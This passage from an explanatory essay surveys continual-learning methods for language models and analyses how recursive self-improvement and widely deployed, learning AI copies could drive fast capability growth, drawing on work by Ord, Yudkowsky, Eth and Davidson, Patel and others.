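A possible remedy, based on the last row of the table, is to mix old data with the new. A company can do this when it retrains a model, but a system that learned from every conversation would have to keep retraining on a growing amount of old data. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference talk by Stephanie Chan, presents results on another possibility. If a network can identify its current task from its input, it may be able to update its weights more precisely. Eliminating forgetting would not necessarily prevent loss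 of plasticity, in which a network becomes slower at learning new things.

### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model prepares the material for its own weight updates. In the inner loop, the model reads something new and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training text and sometimes training settings. Gradient descent then trains the model on the self-edit. To save computing, this step changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added alongside the original ones. In the outer loop, a test measures whether the update helped, and reinforcement learning makes helpful self-edits more likely.

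In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to answer questions about a short passage that was no longer in its input. Its self-edits listed implications of the passage. For example, if the passage said "the ferry first ran in 1872", the model might write that nobody could have taken the ferry in 1870. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the researchers kept the one that led to the best answers. They then fine-tuned the model to write self-edits more like the 50 they had kept, and repeated the process once with new passages.

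| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone added less than a point, so the form of the material mattered a lot. After two rounds, the small model wrote slightly better lessons for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues also chose passages that the model can easily answer questions about when they are in its input, so a stored copy of the passage would probably have worked better for these questions than any weight update.

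The second experiment used a Llama model with a billion weights and simplified puzzles from the first ARC test. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example grids, for instance by rotating them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5 per cent) led to a correct solution, compared with 20 per cent before reinforcement learning. When given only the examples in its input, the model solved none of the puzzles.

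The model therefore learned to choose better settings for its own learning. But a single configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a good configuration could solve them. SEAL may have found a similar configuration without learning to adapt it to each puzzle.

SEAL counts as self-modification in the sense used here, and in the puzzle experiment the model also sets part of the update rule. But the outer loop stays fixed. People wrote it, decided what it rewards, and supplied the questions and their correct answers.

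The main experiments tested each update separately. When Zweiger and colleagues applied updates for eight passages one after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages, although its performance never collapsed completely. They used no protection against forgetting. Training is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Pari said in VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* (2025) that larger models write more useful self-edits, but that the team had not tested whether the skill carries over to entirely new domains. He added that updating weights during use would need new computing infrastructure.

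### Memory at several speeds

*Nested Learning* changes the architecture instead. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new word, but the blocks that hold most long-term knowledge never change during use. Behrouz and colleagues replace them with a series of blocks that update at different intervals. One might change after every few hundred words and another after every few thousand. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but also forget sooner. When a block loses knowledge, it can recover some of it from another block.

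The full design, Hope, also has a module that learns its own update rule. For each piece of text, small networks calculate how large the module's next change should be, how much old content to erase and what the module should learn to produce. These networks update themselves by the same rule. Ordinary training still sets their starting point, and the general formula for an update stays fixed.

To test continual learning, the researchers built the multi-speed blocks into Llama models with roughly 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort text into categories introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They were more accurate than the same Llama models using only in-context learning, and than two existing continual-learning methods. This is good evidence for the multi-speed blocks, but not for the self-modifying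 module, which these models did not appear to use.

Other tests measured how well models find details in a long text. The table gives some results for texts of about 16,000 tokens. The last column shows results with ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying module.

| Detail to find | Transformer | Hope | Hope with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
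| A number | 94.2% | 78.2% | 94.4% |
| A long random code | 40.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| A line among similar ones | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |

Hope mostly did better than other designs without full attention, but on three of these four tasks it was far behind the transformer. Attention has access to every earlier word, while the self-modifying module compresses the text into a memory of limited size and loses details. A system that learns for years would face the same problem on a larger scale, so it would probably still need to keep notes of exact facts.

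Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, is one of the year's most promising methods and doesn't run gradient descent during use. A second network, trained to predict the effect of thousands of steps of gradient descent, reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA adapter for the language model. A commenter on Byrnes's post was impressed that this moves what a model has learned in context into its weights without waiting for fine-tuning. Byrnes doesn't consider it "real" continual learning. The method might let models form lasting memories with much less computation, but storing a document in the weights doesn't by itself show that the model can build new ideas on it.

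### Retraining on what users do

Periodic retraining uses the same update rules as post-training, so it can teach whatever post-training can. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from Claude Code, its programming agent, and adds them to the fine-tuning data for a new model every month. The essay says this could produce very powerful coding agents but would not be continual learning. A programmer who corrects the agent on Monday would have to explain everything again on Tuesday, and the next model might be no better at her project.

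The objection is weaker if we count the whole series of models as the learner. Another commenter on Byrnes's post asks what a cognitive scientist who knew nothing about language models would conclude from watching ChatGPT for several years. The scientist would see it drop behaviour that users disliked and improve at what they rewarded, and might reasonably say that it had learned from experience. On this view, the developers who collect the feedback and run the training are part of the learner. This definition is coherent, but such a system learns in large steps, one with each release.

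Training only on successful sessions also has a drawback. It amounts to rejection fine-tuning, which taught models far less about chaining text functions than reinforcement learning did. A company could instead turn common problems from deployment into practice tasks with automatic checks, but someone would have to build them.

### Shallow and deep learning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, distinguishes two possible meanings of "continual learning". In his view, pretraining gives a model general but shallow intelligence, while reinforcement learning gives it deep and creative ability in narrow fields that developers choose before release. As an example of that deep ability, he cites the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which even models far smaller than the largest achieved through reinforcement learning. Continual learning could then mean that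 a system adapts to a job at the shallow level of pretraining, or that it applies reinforcement learning to itself and adds deep skills as it needs them.

At an accounting firm, for example, a system with shallow continual learning would remember the clients, the software and the partners' preferences. If the firm moved into an unfamiliar kind of valuation, a system with deep continual learning could practise until it was as good at that as models now are at olympiad maths. Nesov expects the shallow kind to be worth a lot of money without making AI much more dangerous. He also thinks the shallow kind could lead step by step to the deep kind.

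The line is probably less sharp than this suggests. Pretraining also taught networks procedures for learning, which is hardly shallow, and much of what reinforcement learning does is make existing abilities more reliable. The distinction still matters in practice because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most work doesn't supply a quick, clear one. A programmer can test code within minutes, while a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a clause holds up in court. Deeper learning on the job may therefore come to programming well before it comes to law.

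Most measured results so far are of the shallow kind. With SEAL, a model learned facts from short passages, and with the multi-speed blocks, models learned to recognise categories of text. SEAL's choice of training settings is closer to a method of learning, but that result covers only eight selected puzzles.

### Announcements and working systems

By late 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised more than this, both vaguely announcing continual learning for 2026. According to Transformer, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful than Patel or Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

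Smaller companies make bolder claims. Engram, a start-up, says on its website that its models "are always training", and its founders discuss this in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It is unclear from this phrase which weights change, how often, and whether the models keep their earlier abilities. Without this information, nobody can compare Engram's models with an ordinary model that keeps good notes.

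Most systems in use still learn only through context and notes, as both *What are the real problems of continual learning?* and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describe.

Notes also have a safety advantage because people can read and delete them, while weight updates are much harder to inspect. Chan warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. If a company let its model's weights change separately for each of a thousand customers, it would soon have a thousand different models to test.

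## How growth depends on whether the learner improves

Some of what a system learns may help it improve further. How quickly its capability grows depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and a simple equation can express this relationship.

### The growth equation

Let K be a system's capability, and suppose for now that a single number can measure it. Then

dK/dt = c × K^p,

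where dK/dt is the rate at which capability rises, c sets the general pace, and p says how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. The table starts at K = 1 and uses c = 0.1 per year.

| p | When K doubles, the rate of gain | K after 5 years | 10 years | 19 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Rises 1.4-fold | 1.56 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
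| 1 | Doubles | 1.65 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | Rises 2.8-fold | 1.78 | 4.0 | 400 | No finite value |

In the last row, K = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², which grows without limit as t approaches 20 years, when the denominator reaches zero. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such growth "singular" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. Something would stop the growth earlier, but the equation could still describe it until then.

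The value of p also depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, which suggests p = 0. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so if we measure a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same progress is exponential and p = 1. Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a number grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

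### A fixed learner with accelerating growth

A system that only learns, using a fixed update rule, can still grow faster and faster, so its p can be above 0. Suppose a translation program learns by ordinary gradient descent, and its owner spends its income on chips for further training. If income rises in proportion to K and every chip adds the same amount of learning, the rate of gain is proportional to K, so p = 1. If doubling the number of chips makes learning only 1.4 times as fast, p is 0.5. The owner could also buy more data, or run more copies and pool what they learn.

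Conversely, a system can rewrite its update rule without raising p, since a single improvement may only increase c. With p = 0, doubling c raises K after 20 years from 3 to 5, but K still grows linearly.

*Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, a forum post, argues that self-modification might bring only this kind of gain. Like gradient descent, an AI with full access to its own weights still has to find a useful change among a vast number of possible ones and work out which part of itself caused a success. The post offers no measurements and leaves out automated researchers, which might speed up progress in other ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides some evidence against the argument, since its gains tapered off sooner when the agent doing the editing could not improve.

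A higher c can matter a lot even if p stays the same. If p = 0.5, making c ten times as large means K reaches 4 after two years instead of twenty. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research would bring a decade's progress every year.

### One-off gains and lasting feedback

In 2008, Yudkowsky illustrated strong and sustained recursion with the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. If the man buys one bond that pays $500 a year and spends that too, he has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his total earnings still grow in a straight line. A compiler that speeds itself up once is similar. If the man instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, his investment grows by 4 per cent a year. In the growth equation, that is p = 1 and c = 0.04.

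Yudkowsky's test for lasting feedback is to give the system a windfall and see whether it then grows faster. He applied this to computer chips, which engineers design using computers. If Intel's engineers suddenly had computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, the power of chips would double every 17 months instead of every 18. A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, expecting design work to speed up almost in proportion to computing power because it relies on simulations, although new manufacturing methods would still need physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how much the work depended on simulation, which suggests that even a well-informed outsider can misjudge the strength of a feedback loop.

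He contrasted this with imaginary researchers who are software running on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed would take 18 months. The researchers would then work twice as fast, so the second would take 9 months and the third 4.5. The whole infinite series of doublings would take only 36 months. This corresponds to p = 2, even though the researchers have become faster but no better at thinking. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and thought it missed the more interesting possibility of smarter minds.

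*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Yudkowsky, gives arguments for both low and high returns. On one view, each further improvement takes exponentially more work. If a system must think ten times as much for each added unit of improvement, it gets little from reinvesting its gains. Against this, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* to then get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that this comparison is greatly simplified. The returns to engineering a neural network could also be quite different from the returns to evolving a brain. He proposes that people on each side write down their return curves so that historical evidence can count against some of them.

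### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated such returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do all AI research while hardware stays fixed, and ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. "Software" includes architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Their measure, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality doubles when the same chips can produce twice as much useful thinking.

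In one example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling in efficiency takes two papers, and after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed if progress fizzles out | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed if progress explodes | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
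| Months needed | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, which means r is above 1. In the explosive case, the doublings shorten so quickly that all of them together would take eight months.

The researchers in this example never get better at research. They only need less chip time to run, so Ord calls this kind of growth an efficiency explosion. Whether it counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether work is measured in papers or in chip time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system to help produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The second doubling takes more papers than the first but less chip time.

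In the growth equation, this example gives p = 2 − 1/r if the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality.

| r | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 times as long |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | The same |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 times as long |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long |

Eth and Davidson estimated r from data on past human research. The research institute Epoch AI had compared growth in the number of researchers with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. For image recognition, its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their overall guess to between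 1 and 4.

But hardware also grew during those years, and more chips let researchers run more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is held fixed. In the growth equation, this range corresponds to p = 0 to p = 1.5, which covers all four curves in the first table. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely", but their range for r also allows for progress that steadily slows.

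Slower progress could still be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would double five times in about 300 days, a 32-fold improvement.

### The length of a round

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Someone finds an improvement, builds it into a new version, and uses that version to look for the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

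Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor also shows how much the speed of growth depends on the time each round takes. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k (the average number of new fissions each fission caused) was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which appear almost immediately, had been enough on their own to give the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

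Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. Large gains per round can't make up for rounds that stay too long. Suppose two systems start at K = 2. System A squares its capability every round, and each round takes a year. System B adds only 1 per round, but its first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

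| Time | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 3 |
| 4 days before the end of year 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 years | 16 | No finite value |
| 4 years | 65,536 | – |

Only B's growth is singular, but nearly all of it comes in the last few days. If B's rounds could never get shorter than a week, B would reach only about 110 after four years, far behind A. So a lack of singular growth is little reassurance, and a system with a singular growth curve may improve slowly for as long as the curve applies.

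Ord thinks there will very probably be a lower limit on how long each round of improvement takes. A new way of manufacturing chips can take decades and better pretraining can take months, while changes to the software around a model may take seconds. He expects these software changes to stop producing improvements if the model itself stays the same. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth would accelerate while the rounds got shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they reached their minimum length, and eventually level off.

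Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could make each run a third as long and still train the new model with ten times as much effective computing. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, but the two views are compatible for the early years, when runs can still be shortened.

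For a system that improves by learning, the length of each round of improvement depends on where its experience comes from. Pretraining takes weeks or months, while SEAL could test a self-edit in under a minute. But a system that learns to prepare tax returns may have to wait a year to find out how the tax office treats them, and becoming more capable doesn't shorten that wait. If each round raised capability by half, yearly rounds would multiply it by 1.5 in a year and monthly rounds by about 130. A system could shorten its rounds by practising on simulated cases, but it would then learn only what the simulation gets right.

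### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how strongly AI already speeds up its own development. Their model has two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find still better ones. In the other, they make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. The model describes each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The total strength is

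direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research).

This total serves as p. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress would slow without more people or chips. If AI became more useful in research and the last value rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1.

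Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents were launched. Over ten points, that would compound to a 2.4-fold increase, compared with the fourfold increase needed to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. Progress can still accelerate below the threshold if companies keep adding chips and staff.

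The estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and these reports may be wrong. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A short series of measurements may not show which path growth is following, because after five years the four curves in the first table range only from 1.50 to 1.78, a gap that noisy tests could easily hide. Ord adds that even precise measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out singular growth, because the strength of the loop may change later.

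The feedback loop could weaken, for instance if research runs short of data, chips for experiments, or people for tasks that AI does badly. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on AI progress, predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste. Cunningham and colleagues also consider whether AI could get better at AI research without getting much better at other work. The loop could then speed up while having little effect on the wider economy.

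Anthropic has published a different kind of evidence, an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. To lead, which is level AL4, is to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, meaning it did large parts under close direction. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

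The company compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own reservations that such measurements have no standard method and that having AI systems judge AI-produced work is risky. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor important figures.

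Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help develop future models faster. But the index measures who does the work, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude's part now takes no time while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be smaller if people spend a lot of time supervising, or if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started. It could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people still lead. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces and the growth in the efficiency of their algorithms, which would come closer to measuring the loop.

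## Takeoff through learning on the job

AI could become more capable through ordinary jobs as well as through AI research. A system could take such jobs, learn from them without any change to its update rule, and end up better than any person at most kinds of work. Something similar has happened in a board game, though nobody has seen it happen in an economy.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2016, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had first trained it on games between people. AlphaGo Zero followed a year later and used no human games. According to DeepMind (2017), it started with random moves and played only against itself. Silver reports in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it surpassed human level after five million games and a couple of days. After three days, it won 100 games to 0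 against the version that had beaten Lee, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore promising sequences of moves. Suppose the network gives move A 60 per cent and move B 30 per cent, but the search finds that B is better and gives it 70 per cent. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that the network favours B from the start and its estimate of the winner fits the result of the game. The next search begins from a better guess and usually finds still better moves. Learning therefore improved the training data for later learning, although the engineers had fixed the architecture, the search and the update rule in advance.

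In a summary of the research paper, Colyer (2017) gives Elo ratings of 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. With that gap, the weaker program should win about one game in 4,000.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts the result as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. ("Foom" is slang for an abrupt, local takeoff.) Hanson had doubted that architecture matters much compared with accumulated knowledge and with specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, and played better as a result. It was also simpler, with one network instead of two. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had mostly based his case for a fast takeoff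 on self-improvement, and concludes that capability can rise very quickly even without it. He admits that he had not predicted AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer science has long had simple tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and in his view AlphaGo Zero was another. He expects a system with broad abilities to need many tools in complicated combinations, where the details matter more than the architecture. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists what could change his view of intelligence, including examples of sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance.

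Language models have since weakened Hanson's argument about breadth, because one architecture and one training objective now underlie systems that can program, translate and explain a contract. But several companies have built such models and none is far ahead of the others, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

Go is also an unusually easy setting for learning. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate it perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. Self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Yudkowsky answers that people had the same closed game and still needed centuries to learn it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines must learn at a human pace, but AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than a person does. It played five million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing one game a day would need 13,700 years to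 play as many.

If each game had taken an hour and only one could run at a time, the training would have taken 570 years. With 10,000 copies playing at once and pooling what they learned, it could have taken three weeks. Running many copies could therefore make up for slow practice, at least if they can pool their learning.

### The broadly deployed intelligence explosion

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, applies this idea to the whole economy. His argument has four premises:

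1. An AI system can learn on the job about as well as a person.
2. Copies of it take many different jobs and learn them at the same time.
3. The copies can merge what they learn into one model.
4. A model that can do every job is in effect a superintelligence.

Patel concludes that such a system could become superintelligent quite quickly without any further progress in algorithms, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". People already divide up the work of learning, but unlike such a system, a surgeon and an engineer can't directly merge what they have learned.

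The scenario does need one advance in algorithms, because no current system meets the first premise. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

In November 2025, Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a similar idea in an interview with Patel. He pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He therefore imagines releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

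Sutskever's system already learns extremely well before it starts work, whereas Patel's only needs to learn as well as a human and becomes superintelligent by merging what its copies learn. If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, as Chollet defines it, Sutskever's system is intelligent from the start, and its jobs only make it more skilled.

Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible, but its speed was hard to predict. He expected the AI workers to be very efficient, but said the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also thought several such systems would most likely appear at roughly the same time.

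### Merging what the copies learn

Ordinary training already merges learning from thousands of chips. Each chip calculates the slopes for its share of the data, and the update uses the average. This works because all the chips hold the same weights at every step. Copies of a model that had spent months in different jobs would have different weights, and averaging those weights could lose some of what each copy had learned.

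The taxi model with two weights shows how. The correct fare is again 2 euros to get in plus 2 euros per kilometre. Two copies start with both weights at 0, and each trains on a single receipt until it gets that fare right.

| Model | Fare for 2 km (correct: 6.00) | Fare for 5 km (correct: 12.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the 2 km receipt | 6.00 | 13.20 |
| Copy trained on the 5 km receipt | 5.08 | 12.00 |
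| Average of the two copies' weights | 5.54 | 12.60 |
| After 100 rounds of training and averaging | 5.94 | 12.14 |
| One model trained on both receipts | 6.00 | 12.00 |

The averaged model gets both fares wrong, although each copy had learned one of them exactly. Repeatedly retraining both copies from the average and merging them again improves the model, but a small error remains even after 100 rounds.

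Averaging can work in practice. In federated learning, phones train copies of a small model, such as one that suggests the next word on a keyboard, and a server averages the changes. Large networks also have more room than the taxi model to store different lessons in different weights. But averaging tends to work less well when the copies have learned very different tasks, and Patel's scenario requires merging what copies learn in thousands of occupations.

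The last approach in the table is to merge experience instead of weights. In Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that agents could do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. Each agent could have a small cognitive core and the knowledge for one job. This looks more promising than averaging weights because distillation already passes skills from one model to another. The central model would still have to avoid forgetting old jobs as it learned new ones, and the company would need its customers' permission to use the records of the agents' work.

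In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel concedes that pooling the weights of different copies may be harder than updating one customer's copy. He expects somebody to solve this "in due time" but gives no evidence. Pooling recorded experience could satisfy the third premise for many jobs, but no one has shown that thousands of copies can be merged when each has learned a different occupation.

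### What the millionth copy adds

Patel himself doubts that learning would keep pace with the number of copies. In December 2025 he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would rarely find anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects a power law, in which each further gain takes many times as many copies.

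Suppose that with n copies of a model, the fraction of a job left to learn is n^(−1/4). The exponent is made up, but any power law has the same general shape.

| Copies in the job | Part still to learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 17.8% |
| 2,000 | 15.0% |
| 100,000 | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% |

The second thousand copies add less than 3 points. A company would do better to place a thousand copies in each of a thousand occupations than a million in one. A rival with a tenth as many copies would be only slightly behind, which fits Patel's expectation that no company will get far ahead. He thinks the first company to make progress on continual learning will release an imperfect version, and that others will soon work out how to copy it. Similar advantages in the past, such as having more chatbot users, have not stopped the leading companies from overtaking each other.

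The last few per cent can still matter a lot. If an AI lawyer handles 97 per cent of cases well but can't tell which ones it gets wrong, somebody has to check them all. Getting the last 3 per cent right might save more labour than all the earlier improvements. Some jobs also keep producing new problems, so copies of an AI researcher might keep learning for much longer than copies of an AI payroll clerk.

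### Experience takes time

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees with Patel that superintelligence across many fields would require deployment. He rejects the idea that AI could reach it inside a data centre by automating AI research. Reed calls his own claims "bombastic" and supports them largely with analogies. His central argument is that getting good at most things takes practice, and that for most jobs AI companies have no record of the steps to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiation, but few people have published a complete record of what they did in a negotiation and how it turned out. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

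Reed argues that learning more from less data wouldn't help where no relevant data exists. He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because a system in a data centre couldn't tell whether its simulated customers behave like real ones. He reports that human maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. And some facts, such as which of two products people will prefer, don't exist until people choose. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he spends weeks preparing a strategy that usually fails about five minutes into a twelve-hour game.

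This supports deployment as a way of learning, but it also suggests that learning would be slow in some jobs. Extra copies can collect more cases at once, but each case still takes just as long. Suppose a million AI consultants each advise a company on a reorganisation, and the results take two years to appear. The system gets a million results at once, but if it changes its advice in response, it has to wait another two years to see how the new advice worked. Five rounds of this take ten years, however many copies there are. In technical support, where a customer reports within minutes whether the fix worked, five rounds could fit into an afternoon.

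A system can avoid some of the waiting by learning from old records. An insurer may have thirty years of claims, and a new system could learn from them in days. But those records show what happened after decisions people made, so they are less useful for predicting the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Capability would probably rise much faster in some occupations than in others.

### Every existing job or any new one

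Merging the experience of many copies could take an AI system beyond any human expert, even if each copy learned no faster than a person. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, has 5,500 consultations a year. If a rare disease comes up once in a million consultations, she has about a one in six chance of seeing it in a 35-year career. Ten thousand copies of an AI doctor working at the same rate would have 55 million consultations a year and see about 55 cases.

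Patel notes that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work, so how well the copies learn each job matters as well as how much they learn in total. If they learned each job only to an average standard, merging them would produce a model that could do unusually many jobs but was not unusually good at any of them. It could still make connections that few people can, such as between a problem in chemistry and a rule in patent law.

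Such a model would have enormous expertise, but it might be no better at learning something new. One could test this by giving it an occupation that no copy had held and comparing how well it learns with how well the model from before the merger does. There is reason to expect an improvement, since varied training made networks better learners in earlier experiments, and training across thousands of occupations would be extremely varied. Loss of plasticity could counteract this improvement over many years.

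Patel's claim that the model would *functionally* be superintelligent doesn't depend on the outcome. If the model can already do every existing job, employers may not care whether it learns quickly. The outcome matters more for scientific research or a new industry, where there may be no experienced worker or finished case to learn from.

### Whether AI has to learn as people do

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the first premise. Patel had compared writing notes for a language model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, fails and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Patel thinks no set of instructions would ever be good enough.

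Mowshowitz doubts this, because a model can take in hundreds of thousands of words of instructions, build tools and call on other copies of itself, and its user can send the same "student" in again in exactly the same state. He says that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He suggests similar fixes for Patel's everyday complaints. A user whose writing assistant forgets his style can give it edited examples, and a programmer whose assistant keeps undoing an improvement can explain the improvement in a code comment.

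Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underestimates what it takes to train people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, while few companies have put comparable effort into training AI for one job. He would bet on earlier dates than Patel's, though he expects the solution to look different from human learning.

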